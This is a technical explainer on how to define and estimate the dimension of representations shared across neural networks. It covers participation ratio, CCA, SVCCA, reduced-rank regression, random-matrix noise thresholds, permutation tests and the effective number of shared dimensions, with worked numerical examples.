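# The intrinsic dimension of representations shared across neural networks, and how it is estimated

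## What networks can share, and three meanings of its dimension

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces a number for that input. The numbers from one layer form its representation of the input. Training starts from random settings, so two networks trained on the same task with the same data end up with different units. Their representations still tend to vary together across inputs along some directions. These directions form the *shared subspace* of the two networks, and its dimension is one measure of how much the networks have in common.

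*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) trained four image classifiers from different random starts and found that small groups of units spanned similar subspaces across networks, although the individual units differed. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to compare whole layers as subspaces, partly to measure how many dimensions a layer really uses.

### The activation matrix and its spectrum

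Suppose an analyst gives a network n inputs and records the responses of the p units in one layer. The responses form an *activation matrix* X, with one row per input and one column per unit. Giving a second network the same inputs in the same order produces a matrix Y. Each row of X then corresponds to the same input as the matching row of Y, even if the matrices have different numbers of columns. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) start from such a pair of matrices for every measure of representational similarity in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

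Each row of the table represents one input as a point in a space with p axes, and the rows together form a cloud of points. Each column lists one unit's responses to the n inputs, and Raghu and colleagues define a layer as the subspace spanned by its units' columns. Reading the table by columns gives "shared" a meaning. The axes of the two point clouds are unrelated, but the columns of X and Y all list responses to the same n inputs, so the subspaces they span can overlap.

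The analyst usually first centres the table by subtracting each column's mean from that column. Otherwise the largest direction in the data may just be the average response. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how varied language models' answers are, computes its dimensions on centred data because the mean direction dominates the uncentred data. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that subtracting the mean of each row, across units, generally gives a different dimension.

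The covariance matrix of the centred table, C = XᵀX/(n−1), is a p-by-p table of how each pair of units varies together. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction of most variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on. These principal directions are the eigenvectors of C, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues in descending order, λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on, are the *spectrum*, and their sum is the total variance of the layer. With n centred inputs, at most n−1 eigenvalues can be nonzero, however many units the layer has.

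### Which differences to ignore

The order of units in a layer is arbitrary, so column 7 of X need not correspond to column 7 of Y. If the units are shuffled and their outgoing connections are reordered to match, the network still computes exactly the same function.

Pairing each unit with its best match in another network aligns the two networks only partly. Li and colleagues paired the units of two of their networks by correlation over the ImageNet validation images. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. They suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units to represent the same subspace. For example, one network might have six filters for human faces and the other five, so a one-to-one pairing would leave one filter without a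 partner.

This can happen even when the networks share every dimension. Suppose network A has two units whose responses, a and b, are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and network B has two units that respond with (a+b)/√2 and (a−b)/√2. No unit in A correlates with any unit in B at more than 0.71 in absolute value. Yet a 45-degree rotation with a reflection turns one network's table of responses exactly into the other's, so the networks share both dimensions.

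So the analyst has to decide in advance which maps between representations to allow. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) formally defines two representations as equivalent if some map in a chosen class carries one onto the other. The strictest common choice allows only reordering of units. A wider class allows rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances and angles between inputs. Invertible linear maps form a still wider class, and may also stretch some directions and squash others. Affine maps add a constant shift, though centring has already removed it.

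Researchers disagree about which transformations a similarity score should ignore. Raghu and colleagues favour ignoring all invertible linear maps, because the next layer can undo any such map with its own weights, leaving the network's behaviour unchanged. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) accept that the next layer can do this, but reject the conclusion that a score should ignore all these maps. They prove that such a score gives the same value to every representation whose rank equals the number of inputs. This is because, if a layer has 1,000 linearly independent columns over 1,000 inputs, weighted sums of those columns can reproduce any list of 1,000 numbers, including random noise.

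Their other objection applies even with unlimited inputs. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is sensitive to stretching, and networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components. A comparison that ignores stretching discards this information, so it counts a direction as fully shared even if it carries half of one network's variance and a thousandth of the other's. That seems right for measuring what a linear readout could extract from both networks, but wrong for measuring whether the same features are equally prominent in both.

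Nonlinear maps can match responses that linear maps can't. If a unit in A responds with a normally distributed value a, and a unit in B responds with a³, the linear correlation between them is only about 0.77, although each determines the other exactly. Williams and colleagues handle such cases by passing the activations through a nonlinear feature map, then aligning the results linearly. But with a flexible enough map, almost any two networks can appear to agree. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in their tutorial *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, warn that a high correlation between two transformed data sets may be a product of the transformations, especially when the analyst picks them from a rich class.

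### Rank, effective and manifold dimension

Even for a single network, "dimension" has several meanings. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) complain in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* that neuroscientists lack a common terminology for it. Usage in the machine-learning literature is no more consistent. Jazayeri and Ostojic reserve "intrinsic dimension" for the number of independent variables behind the data, while Raghu and colleagues use "intrinsic dimensionality" for the number of linear directions. It is safest to treat *intrinsic dimension* as a general name and check which of three quantities each author has computed.

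The *rank dimension* is the number of linear directions needed to contain the representation. For one network, this is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, so a spectrum of 4, 2, 1, 1 has rank 4. Rank ignores the size of the eigenvalues, so adding a fifth of 0.01 would raise it to 5. Since real activations nearly always have some small variance in every direction, researchers often count only the directions needed to reach a set share of the variance. For the spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1, an 80% threshold gives three directions and a 99% threshold gives four.

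The *effective dimension* is a soft count that gives large eigenvalues more say. Its usual measure is the *participation ratio*,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

For eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the sum is 8 and the sum of squares is 22, so the participation ratio is 64/22, or about 2.9. Adding the stray eigenvalue of 0.01 moves it only from 2.91 to 2.92. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly D, and it never exceeds the rank. Effective rank, another soft count, is based on the entropy of the spectrum. It gives 3.4 for the same four eigenvalues because it is more sensitive to the small ones. Two researchers can therefore correctly report different effective dimensions for the same data.

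The *manifold dimension* does not require the points to lie in a flat space. A manifold is a continuous set of points that may be curved, and its dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within a small region of it. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) describes it as the minimum number of coordinates that specify a data point approximately without losing information. Points on a ring need one coordinate, an angle, whether the ring lies flat in two dimensions or twists through ten.

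Estimators of manifold dimension commonly use distances between neighbouring points. In d dimensions, the number of points within a small radius grows as the d-th power of the radius. Including twice as many neighbours therefore means increasing the radius by a factor of 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a surface, and 1.07 in ten dimensions. Measuring this factor around many points gives an estimate of d.

A closed curve built from several frequencies shows how much the three quantities can differ. Suppose a representation has coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, and so on up to cos kt, sin kt, where the angle t runs around a circle. The single number t determines each point, so the manifold dimension is 1. But no coordinate is a weighted sum of the others, so enough points along the curve span 2k linear directions.

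| Set of points | Rank dimension | Participation ratio | Manifold dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid cloud with variances 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.9 | 4 |
| Flat ring | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Closed curve, three frequencies, equal amplitudes | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Closed curve, three frequencies, amplitudes 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 6 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Flat sheet, ten times as long as it is wide | 2 | 1.02 | 2 |

The last row shows that effective dimension does not always lie between the other two. A long thin sheet, for example, has a participation ratio well below its manifold dimension.

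Such curves occur in real models. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied how word embeddings and large language models represent the months of the year. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the interval between them, and from this symmetry they derive a closed loop with one cosine and sine pair per frequency. Twelve months allow at most five full pairs and one leftover direction, 11 directions in all. By their formula, the amplitudes fall roughly in proportion to 1/frequency when the association between months decays slowly with the interval. From this one can calculate that the participation ratio approaches 5 as frequencies are added. The rank of such a loop can therefore grow without limit while its effective dimension stays below 5 and its manifold dimension stays at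 1.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a similar case in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model prose wrapped at fixed line widths and averaged its layer 2 activations for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting one-dimensional curve, and six principal directions capture 95% of their variance. The figure of six applies only to the averages, since averaging removes everything else the layer represents about the text. The model does use these six directions, because replacing the activations within them was enough to change where it broke lines.

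Which of the three dimensions two equivalent networks must share depends on which maps are allowed between them. Rotations preserve all three. An invertible linear map preserves rank and manifold dimension but can change the participation ratio. For example, rescaling the spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1 to 1, 1, 1, 1 raises it from 2.9 to 4. Bending a flat ring into a warped one, by a smooth map with a smooth inverse, preserves only the manifold dimension. So if two networks count as equivalent up to any invertible linear map, the participation ratio should not be reported as something they share unless a further rule fixes the scale of each direction.

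### Relative to inputs, layer, pooling and maps

A shared dimension is a property of a particular comparison between networks, and it can change a good deal with the inputs. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) shows this effect for manifold dimension in a single language model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers used 10,000 text samples per word class, took the activations at the last word of each sample, and estimated dimension from the distances between neighbours, up to the 128th neighbour. Nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. When the researchers used 25 words from each class, with 400 samples per word, the order reversed.

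They attribute the reversal to which points are neighbours. Samples of the same word cluster together, so when each word has more than 128 samples, the estimator measures how one word varies across contexts. When each word has far fewer, it measures how words differ from each other. In the unmatched comparison, nouns averaged about four samples each and prepositions about 230, so the two estimates probably measured different things.

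The dimension also varies by layer. Chun and colleagues measured the participation ratio of sentence representations in Llama 3, separately for nine languages, and found that it rises towards the middle layers and then falls.

*Pooling* combines the vectors from many positions in an input into one row of the activation matrix, and authors often mention it only in passing. A language model produces a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the analyst may keep the last one or average them. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that averaging over generated tokens gives higher alignment with vision models than any individual token does. Alignment is a similarity score, not a dimension, but both are computed from the same pooled matrix.

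In an image network, the choice can greatly change the shape of the table. The first convolutional layer of the networks that Li and colleagues trained has 96 channels at each of 55 × 55 positions. If each position is a separate row, the table has 96 columns and its rank cannot exceed 96. If each position is a separate set of units, the table has 290,400 columns, and the number of images limits the rank instead. Raghu and colleagues use the first arrangement to compare two versions of the same layer and the second to compare different layers, where positions do not correspond.

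### Population value and sample estimate

All the definitions so far apply to whatever table the analyst has, but the quantity of interest usually concerns inputs in general. Chun and colleagues define the population value of the participation ratio as the one for an unlimited supply of inputs and units. The naive estimate, from a table with n inputs and p units, follows approximately

1/naive ≈ 1/n + 1/p + 1/true,

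provided that all three numbers are large and that the rows, and likewise the columns, are of similar length. With a true value of 50, 200 inputs and 100 units, the formula gives about 29. For an artificial network one can record every unit, so the 1/p term drops out if the existing layer is the object of study. The inputs remain a problem. If the true value for a layer is 100, then 483 sentences give an estimate of about 83, and 48 sentences give about 32.

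The bias arises because the naive formula multiplies some responses by other responses to the same input, and these products do not average out to the population quantity. Chun and colleagues remove these products and average only over distinct inputs and distinct units. In simulations with a known dimension of 50, their corrected estimate stays close to 50 over a wide range of table sizes. The correction helps less when the inputs are badly chosen, because more samples from the wrong population only give a more precise estimate for that population.

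An estimated dimension may reflect what the networks learned from their data, or something else may have produced it. Using too few inputs lowers the participation ratio and lets flexible maps find agreement between unrelated tables. Another possible source is *estimator regularisation*, meaning any penalty, truncation or rank limit that the analyst applies during the comparison. For instance, Raghu and colleagues generally keep only enough directions to explain 99% of each layer's variance before they compare two layers, so the number of shared directions cannot exceed the number kept. A third is *training regularisation*, which covers anything in training that favours simpler networks, such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The trained networks really do have the resulting dimension, so increasing the sample size or changing the estimator will not remove the effect. To find out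 whether the data or the regularisation is responsible, one has to train networks under different settings and measure again.

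## Counting shared directions between two networks

Counting shared directions requires a rule for matching a direction in one network with a direction in the other. The standard rule is *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), which the statistician Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936. CCA finds a weighted sum of one network's units and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. Their correlation is the first *canonical correlation*. The second is the highest correlation between weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on until the narrower layer has no directions left.

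### Canonical correlation analysis, step by step

There is no need to search for the weights one pair at a time. Kornblith and colleagues write the canonical correlations in terms of bases, which gives a procedure of four steps:

1. Centre the columns of both activation matrices, X and Y.
2. Compute an orthonormal basis Q₁ for the columns of X, for example by QR decomposition. Its columns have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, and their weighted sums reproduce every column of X. Compute Q₂ for Y in the same way.
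3. Multiply the bases to get M = Q₁ᵀQ₂. Each entry of M is the correlation between one basis column from X and one from Y.
4. Take the singular values of M. These are the canonical correlations, in descending order.

The last step works because every length-1 weighted sum of X's units equals Q₁a for some length-1 vector a, and every length-1 weighted sum of Y's units equals Q₂b for some length-1 vector b. The correlation between the two sums is aᵀMb, and its largest possible value is, by definition, the largest singular value of M.

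In the earlier pair of networks, A has units a and b, and B has units (a+b)/√2 and (a−b)/√2. The entries of M are 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 and −0.71, but both singular values are 1, so CCA correctly counts two shared directions.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, derive the same numbers by first whitening each layer. Whitening makes a layer's directions uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, so CCA discards the original differences in variance at this step.

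Counting shared directions with CCA requires a cut-off on the canonical correlations, which the analyst either picks or derives from the level that chance would reach. Suppose the correlations are 0.99, 0.95, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05. A cut-off at 0.5 gives three shared directions. Counting only perfect correlations gives zero, because no direction lies exactly in both subspaces. Counting every correlation above zero gives five, which is the rank of the cross-covariance matrix (the table of covariances between the units of X and those of Y). These last two counts are nearly useless for real networks, because two different functions of the same inputs are seldom perfectly correlated or perfectly uncorrelated.

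### Reduced-rank regression

The other common method predicts one network from the other. Neuroscientists use *reduced-rank regression* to find the "communication subspace" between two brain areas. *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) sets out the mathematics. The model is Y ≈ XW, where W is a weight matrix of rank at most r, so the prediction depends on at most r directions in X.

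The estimate takes three steps. First, ordinary least squares gives the unrestricted weights, W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. Principal component analysis of the predictions XW then finds the r directions along which they vary most. Finally, the analyst projects the predictions onto those directions.

Truncating W to its r largest singular values, without using the predictions, can keep the wrong direction. In an example from Wu and Pillow, the weights on one input direction are twice as large as those on a second, but the second has nine times the variance. The first direction contributes 2² × 1 = 4 units of predicted variance and the second contributes 1² × 9 = 9. With r = 1, truncating W keeps the first direction, while reduced-rank regression keeps the second.

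Analysts usually choose r by cross-validation. They divide the inputs into, say, ten parts, fit the model for each r on nine of them, and measure the prediction error on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, then choose the r with the lowest average error. A more cautious rule is to choose the smallest r whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. On a recording of 111 neurons in primate visual area V1 and 37 in V2, Wu and Pillow found the best prediction at rank 4. Adding a ridge penalty, which shrinks the weights, moved the best rank to 7, so this count too depends on the analyst's settings.

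Cross-validation selects the rank that predicts best, which may not be the true rank. *Stability Approach to Regularization Selection for Reduced-Rank Regression* (2022) proposes choosing the rank by how stable the estimate is across subsamples, and reports that this gives more accurate ranks than cross-validation in simulations. *On Cross-validation for Sparse Reduced Rank Regression* (2018) warns that the separate training runs may produce inconsistent models, in which case their average error does not describe any one of them. *Near-optimal Rank Adaptive Inference of High Dimensional Matrices* (2025) targets an effective rank, which its algorithm infers from the data. Its lower bounds on the number of samples depend on the singular values of W and the covariance of the regression inputs. Weak directions need more data, so a rank of 4 from one sample and 7 from a larger one need not conflict.

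With unlimited inputs, CCA and reduced-rank regression would agree on the number of directions with any nonzero correlation, since W and the cross-covariance matrix have the same rank. On real samples, CCA with a cut-off counts directions that correlate strongly, however little variance they carry. Reduced-rank regression counts directions of Y that X predicts well enough to lower the error on new inputs, and a direction with little variance in Y can hardly lower it. If Y is whitened first, the two methods give equivalent solutions. CCA is symmetric, but regression can give a different rank when predicting network A from network B than when predicting B from A.

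### Too few inputs

Scores that are unchanged by invertible linear maps, such as CCA, fail when the layers have at least as many units as there are inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove this as follows. Let X and Y be tables with n rows and p columns, each of rank n, so that p is at least n. We can add p−n rows to the bottom of X to make an invertible square matrix X′, and do the same for Y to make Y′. Then A = X′⁻¹Y′ is an invertible linear map with X′A = Y′, and the first n rows give XA = Y.

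So some invertible linear map turns X exactly into Y, whatever the two tables contain. If a similarity score is unchanged by such maps, it must be the same for X and Y as for X and itself, which is the score for a perfect match.

The singular values show the same thing. Centred lists of n numbers form a space of n−1 dimensions, so a layer with n−1 linearly independent centred columns spans the whole space. If both layers span it, M is a square matrix with orthonormal columns, and all its singular values are 1. With 483 sentences and layers of 4,096 units, a common width for language models, CCA will therefore normally give 482 perfectly shared directions between any two networks.

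The failure starts before the layers reach that width. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023) point out in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis* that if p + q exceeds n, at least p + q − n of the canonical correlations equal 1. For the same reason, two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space must share at least a line, since 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Two unrelated layers of 600 units each, compared over 1,000 inputs, must share at least 200 directions exactly.

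Collecting more inputs is not always possible. Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional networks have layers with more units than the training set has examples, so a valid comparison would require more examples than the networks were trained on.

### Correlations from noise

With more inputs than p + q, the forced perfect correlations disappear, but high correlations from chance remain. Random-matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of large random tables, gives their size. Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors*, state the law and credit it essentially to Wachter, who published it in 1980. Let c₁ = p/n and c₂ = q/n. If the two tables are independent Gaussian noise, then as p, q and n grow in proportion, the largest squared canonical correlation tends to

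d₊ = (√(c₁(1−c₂)) + √(c₂(1−c₁)))².

With 250 directions in each network and 1,000 inputs, c₁ and c₂ are both 0.25 and d₊ is 0.75, so the largest correlation is about 0.87 even though the networks have nothing in common. The full distribution that Bao and colleagues give implies that about 108 of the 250 correlations exceed 0.5, so an analyst who used 0.5 as a cut-off would report a shared subspace of about 108 dimensions. A soft count, which sums the squared correlations, would give about 62, because the expected sum for noise is pq/n.

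Real shared directions have to stand out against this background. Bao and colleagues prove that there is a threshold for the true squared correlation r,

r_c = √(c₁c₂ / ((1−c₁)(1−c₂))).

Below the threshold, the sample correlation ends up at the edge of the noise, where nothing distinguishes it from chance. Above it, the squared sample correlation separates from the noise and tends to

r(1 − c₁ + c₁/r)(1 − c₂ + c₂/r),

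which is always larger than r. In the example with 250 directions and 1,000 inputs, the threshold is a true correlation of 0.58. A true correlation of 0.71 appears as 0.88, barely above the 0.87 that noise alone would give. Because the inflation follows a known formula, the analyst can reverse it and recover the 0.71.

The formulas show how quickly more inputs help. For two networks with 250 directions each, they give:

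| Inputs | Correlations forced to equal 1 | Largest correlation from noise | Weakest true correlation that stands out | Sum of squared correlations from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 1 | none | 250 |
| 400 | 100 | 1 | none | 156 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 62 |
| 2,500 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 6 |
| 25,000 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.5 |

Bao and colleagues also use the law to count shared directions, by counting the squared correlations that exceed d₊ by a small margin. They prove that this gives the right number of above-threshold directions as the tables grow. In one simulation they used 1,000 inputs, tables of 110 and 55 variables, and four true squared correlations of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Their rule counted four directions in 905 of 1,000 runs. AIC, a standard criterion that trades fit against the number of parameters, counted four in 488 runs.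 BIC, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily, counted two or fewer in every run. When they raised the numbers of variables to 260 and 130, the weakest correlation fell below the threshold. Their rule then usually counted three, while AIC always counted six or more.

Bao and colleagues applied the rule to a small survey of limestone grassland, with eight plant species, six soil variables and 44 samples. The two largest canonical correlations were 0.91 and 0.72. Only the first exceeded the noise edge of 0.73, and it fell to 0.86 after correction for inflation.

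An analyst could use CCA to count the shared directions correctly and still be badly wrong about what they represent. Pu, Zhang and Hu (2026) prove in *Asymptotic Theory for Sample Canonical Direction Alignment in High-Dimensional Spiked CCA* that below the threshold the estimated weights become orthogonal to the true ones. Above it, a fixed angle remains between them unless the number of inputs grows faster than the number of units. For the true correlation of 0.71 in the example, their formula gives an angle of 45 degrees. Bykhovskaya and Gorin instead measure the angle between the true and estimated responses over the inputs, an angle that does not depend on how the units are scaled, and their formula gives 41 degrees.

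Neural networks only partly meet the assumptions behind these results. The Gaussian assumption is the least worrying, because Ma and Yang (2021), in *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors with finite rank correlations*, prove the same threshold for a much wider class of distributions, and simulations by Bykhovskaya and Gorin with uniform and heavy-tailed noise closely match the predicted angles. A bigger problem is that the basic theory treats inputs as independent samples, which neighbouring tokens in a document are not. A sample of 10,000 tokens may therefore carry only as much information as far fewer independent inputs, and the true noise edge will be higher than the formula gives. The theory also assumes a small, fixed number of shared directions against pure noise. Two trained networks more plausibly have many correlations that decline gradually,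 with no gap to mark where counting should stop.

### More inputs and fewer directions

The most direct remedy is to use more inputs. No other remedy lowers the noise, reduces the inflation and brings the estimated directions closer to the true ones without discarding part of either layer. For two layers of equal width p, the largest noise correlation is roughly 2√(p/n) when the number of inputs n is large. Bringing it below 0.1 for layers of 4,096 units takes about 1.6 million independent inputs, which is feasible for text but usually not for a labelled image set.

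The ratio of inputs to units matters more than the number of inputs. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, simulated data with known correlations and found that the errors of CCA depend mainly on samples per feature, counting the features of both tables together. Published studies that relate brain scans to behaviour typically have about five samples per feature. In simulations with similar ratios, CCA overestimated the correlations and its weights could be unreliable. Comparing two networks of 250 directions each on 1,000 inputs gives only two samples per feature.

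If more inputs are not available, the analyst can reduce the number of directions before running CCA. Raghu and colleagues proposed doing this with *singular vector CCA* (SVCCA), which cuts each layer down to the leading directions that explain 99% of its variance, as described earlier, and runs CCA on those. The usual summary is the mean of the canonical correlations. With 10,000 inputs, reducing two layers from 4,096 units to 200 directions each lowers the noise edge from 0.98 to 0.28.

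CCA divides by the variance along each direction, so tiny variances make its results unstable. SVCCA avoids this by removing low-variance directions first. It reduces each network's representation separately, so the reduction itself cannot create agreement between the networks.

A reduction that uses both tables can create spurious correlations. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* re-examined a method that first selected the brain-connectivity features most correlated with patients' symptoms, then ran CCA between those features and the symptoms in the same patients. The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.98. Neither was significant in a permutation test that repeated both the selection and the CCA, and both fell to about zero on held-out patients.

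SVCCA keeps the directions with the most variance in each network, but these are not necessarily the directions the networks share. Abdelaleem, Roman and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction*, simulated two tables of 1,000 variables with one shared signal and one private signal in each. When they kept a single principal component per table and the private signal was stronger, they lost the shared signal, however many samples they had. Keeping two components recovered it. With 30 private signals per table, PCA performed poorly even when each private signal was fairly weak. Karakasis and Saad describe a similar problem in radio, where two base stations both receive faint signals from phones at the boundary between them. Each station also receives much stronger signals from nearby phones, so ranking by strength discards the signals that the stations share, whereas CCA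 can recover them. Reports of SVCCA results should therefore include the truncation level, because it directly affects the number of shared directions counted.

For artificial networks, it is better to record every unit and then reduce the dimension than to drop units at random. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, show that sampling only some of a network's units systematically lowers its measured similarity to another network, because the leading directions of the sample differ from those of the full layer. Their work was motivated by brain recordings, where researchers can record only a few neurons.

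*Projection-weighted CCA* keeps all the directions but weights them unequally in the summary. Morcos and colleagues observed that a plain mean treats every canonical correlation as equally important, although networks do not use all their dimensions. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing long after performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that stabilised early stayed stable, while the 100 least stable kept changing. The method therefore weights each correlation by how much of the layer its direction accounts for. The weight is the sum of the absolute dot products between the direction's responses and those of each unit, divided by the total of these sums over all directions.

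One synthetic test compared two networks with a fixed set of common dimensions and a growing share of unrelated ones. As the unrelated share grew, the plain mean of the canonical correlations fell steeply, the projection-weighted mean stayed nearly level, and SVCCA came in between. The weighting doesn't change the correlations themselves, so if too few inputs have forced them all to 1, the weighted mean is also 1. Because projection weighting produces a score between 0 and 1, it can show that the shared directions matter to a layer but not how many there are.

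### Testing each direction by permutation

The analyst can estimate the noise from the data instead of using a formula. Shuffling the rows of Y breaks the correspondence between the networks' inputs but keeps everything else about each table. Running CCA on many shuffled copies shows what correlations arise by chance, and the p-value is the share of copies that match or exceed the real correlation. This *permutation null* needs no Gaussian assumption, and it accounts for earlier steps such as truncation if the analyst repeats them on each copy. When the layers are wider than the number of inputs, the real data and the shuffled copies both give perfect correlations, so the test correctly finds no evidence of anything shared.

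The simple permutation test, however, is valid only for the first canonical correlation. Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020) show in *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis* that it produces too many false positives for all the later ones. One reason is that the shuffled tables still contain the variance that earlier directions have already explained. The other is that the test compares the second real correlation with the second-largest shuffled one, when it should use the largest correlation that chance can produce from the remaining variance.

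Their procedure removes the directions one at a time:

1. Run CCA once, and replace each table by its canonical variables, the weighted sums that CCA found. If one layer is wider, add the directions that CCA left out, so that nothing is lost.
2. To test direction k, drop the first k−1 variables from both tables, shuffle the rows of one, run CCA on the remainder, and record the largest correlation. Repeat many times.
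3. Compare the k-th real correlation with these values. If it passes, go on to direction k+1. If it fails, stop.

The count is the number of directions that passed. Each direction's adjusted p-value is the highest p-value so far, so a weaker direction cannot appear more significant than a stronger one before it. The stopping rule controls the chance of any false positive across the whole series, so no further correction for multiple tests is needed.

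The rows must be exchangeable, meaning that any order would be equally likely if the networks shared nothing. Winkler and colleagues show that first subtracting the effect of a nuisance variable, such as sentence length, breaks this condition unless the analyst transforms the residuals. Using several tokens from the same document also breaks it, so shuffling whole documents or taking one token from each is safer.

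A permutation test can show that a correlation is above zero, but not that it is large. In the 250-direction example with 1,000 inputs, the test will miss true correlations below about 0.58, because correlations in the shuffled tables reach the same noise edge that the formula gives. With a million inputs, it will accept correlations of a few hundredths. The count therefore tends to rise with the sample size even though the networks have not changed, and it has a stable meaning only if the analyst also sets a minimum correlation.

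### Measuring correlation on held-out inputs

A fair estimate of the size of the correlations needs inputs that were not used to choose the weights. The analyst splits the inputs, runs CCA on one part, applies the weights to the other part, and correlates each pair of weighted sums there. For unrelated networks, these held-out correlations scatter around zero, however high the original ones were. This works even if the layers have more units than there are inputs, provided the fitting method still gives definite weights. Reduced-rank regression with cross-validation has the same protection, because cross-validation scores each rank by its predictions on inputs that were not used for fitting.

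The drawback is that held-out correlations tend to be too low. In simulations by Helmer and colleagues, they fell short of the true value by about as much as the original correlations exceeded it. They fall short because the estimated weights point away from the true ones, and the shortfall can be larger than the original inflation. In the example with a true correlation of 0.71 and an original estimate of 0.88, both sets of weights are 45 degrees off, so the expected correlation on new inputs is 0.71 × cos 45° × cos 45°, or about 0.35. A count based on held-out correlations will therefore tend to leave out weak directions that the networks do share.

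The neuroscience study *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* applies several of these remedies to a simulated network with two connected areas. The researchers ran 1,000 trials and reduced each area to its ten largest principal components. They ran CCA on half of the trials, measured the correlations on the other half, and repeated this with 250 different splits. They found two shared dimensions, as they had expected.

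For trained networks, if sentences from one document, or crops of one photograph, fall on both sides of the split, the held-out inputs are partly copies of the fitted ones, and chance agreement can carry over. Assigning whole documents or photographs to one side avoids this. An analyst who uses held-out correlations to choose the number of directions also needs a third set of inputs to measure how strongly those directions correlate, because selecting directions for high correlation on one set inflates their correlations on that set.

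## Weighting shared directions by the variance they carry

CCA counts all shared directions equally, regardless of how much variance they carry, so ten shared directions may account for most of the variance in two networks' representations or for almost none of it. In *The Effective Number of Shared Dimensions Between Paired Datasets*, Giaffar, Rullán Buxó and Aoi (2024) propose the *effective number of shared dimensions* (ENSD), a soft count that gives more weight to directions with more variance in both networks. ENSD extends the participation ratio from one activation matrix to two.

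### From the participation ratio to the ENSD

The derivation uses a network's *Gram matrix*, K = XXᵀ, where X is the centred activation matrix. K has one row and one column per input. Each entry is the dot product of the network's responses to two inputs, and it is large when the network represents them similarly. The nonzero eigenvalues of K are those of the covariance matrix multiplied by a constant, so the trace of K, the sum of its diagonal entries, is proportional to the total variance.

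Dividing K by its trace gives a normalised matrix K̂, whose eigenvalues p₁, p₂, … are shares of the variance and add up to 1. The participation ratio is then

PR = 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …) = 1/tr(K̂K̂).

Now let G = PR × K̂. The trace of GG is PR² × 1/PR, which is PR again. Giaffar and colleagues replace one of the two copies of G with the matrix from the other network:

ENSD = tr(G_A G_B) = PR_A × PR_B × tr(K̂_A K̂_B).

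The last factor multiplies matching entries of the two Gram matrices and sums the products, so it is large when the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in both networks. Both networks must be given the same inputs, but they can have different numbers of units. If a rotation turns one network's table into the other's, the ENSD equals their common participation ratio. The ENSD is zero if no unit in A correlates with any unit in B. Rescaling a whole network doesn't change the ENSD, but stretching a single direction does.

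### Variance shares and overlaps

Let p_i be the share of A's variance along its i-th principal direction and q_j the share of B's variance along its j-th. Let w_ij be the correlation, over the inputs, between A's responses along the first of these directions and B's along the second. Then

ENSD = Σ_i Σ_j p_i q_j w_ij² / (Σ_i p_i² × Σ_j q_j²).

A pair of directions adds much to the ENSD only if the two correlate and both carry a large share of the variance. Suppose both networks have the spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1, so each has a participation ratio of 2.9. If they share all four directions, in the same order, the ENSD is 2.9. If they share only the two strongest, it is 2.6, and if they share only the two weakest, it is 0.3. CCA would count two shared directions in each of the last two cases.

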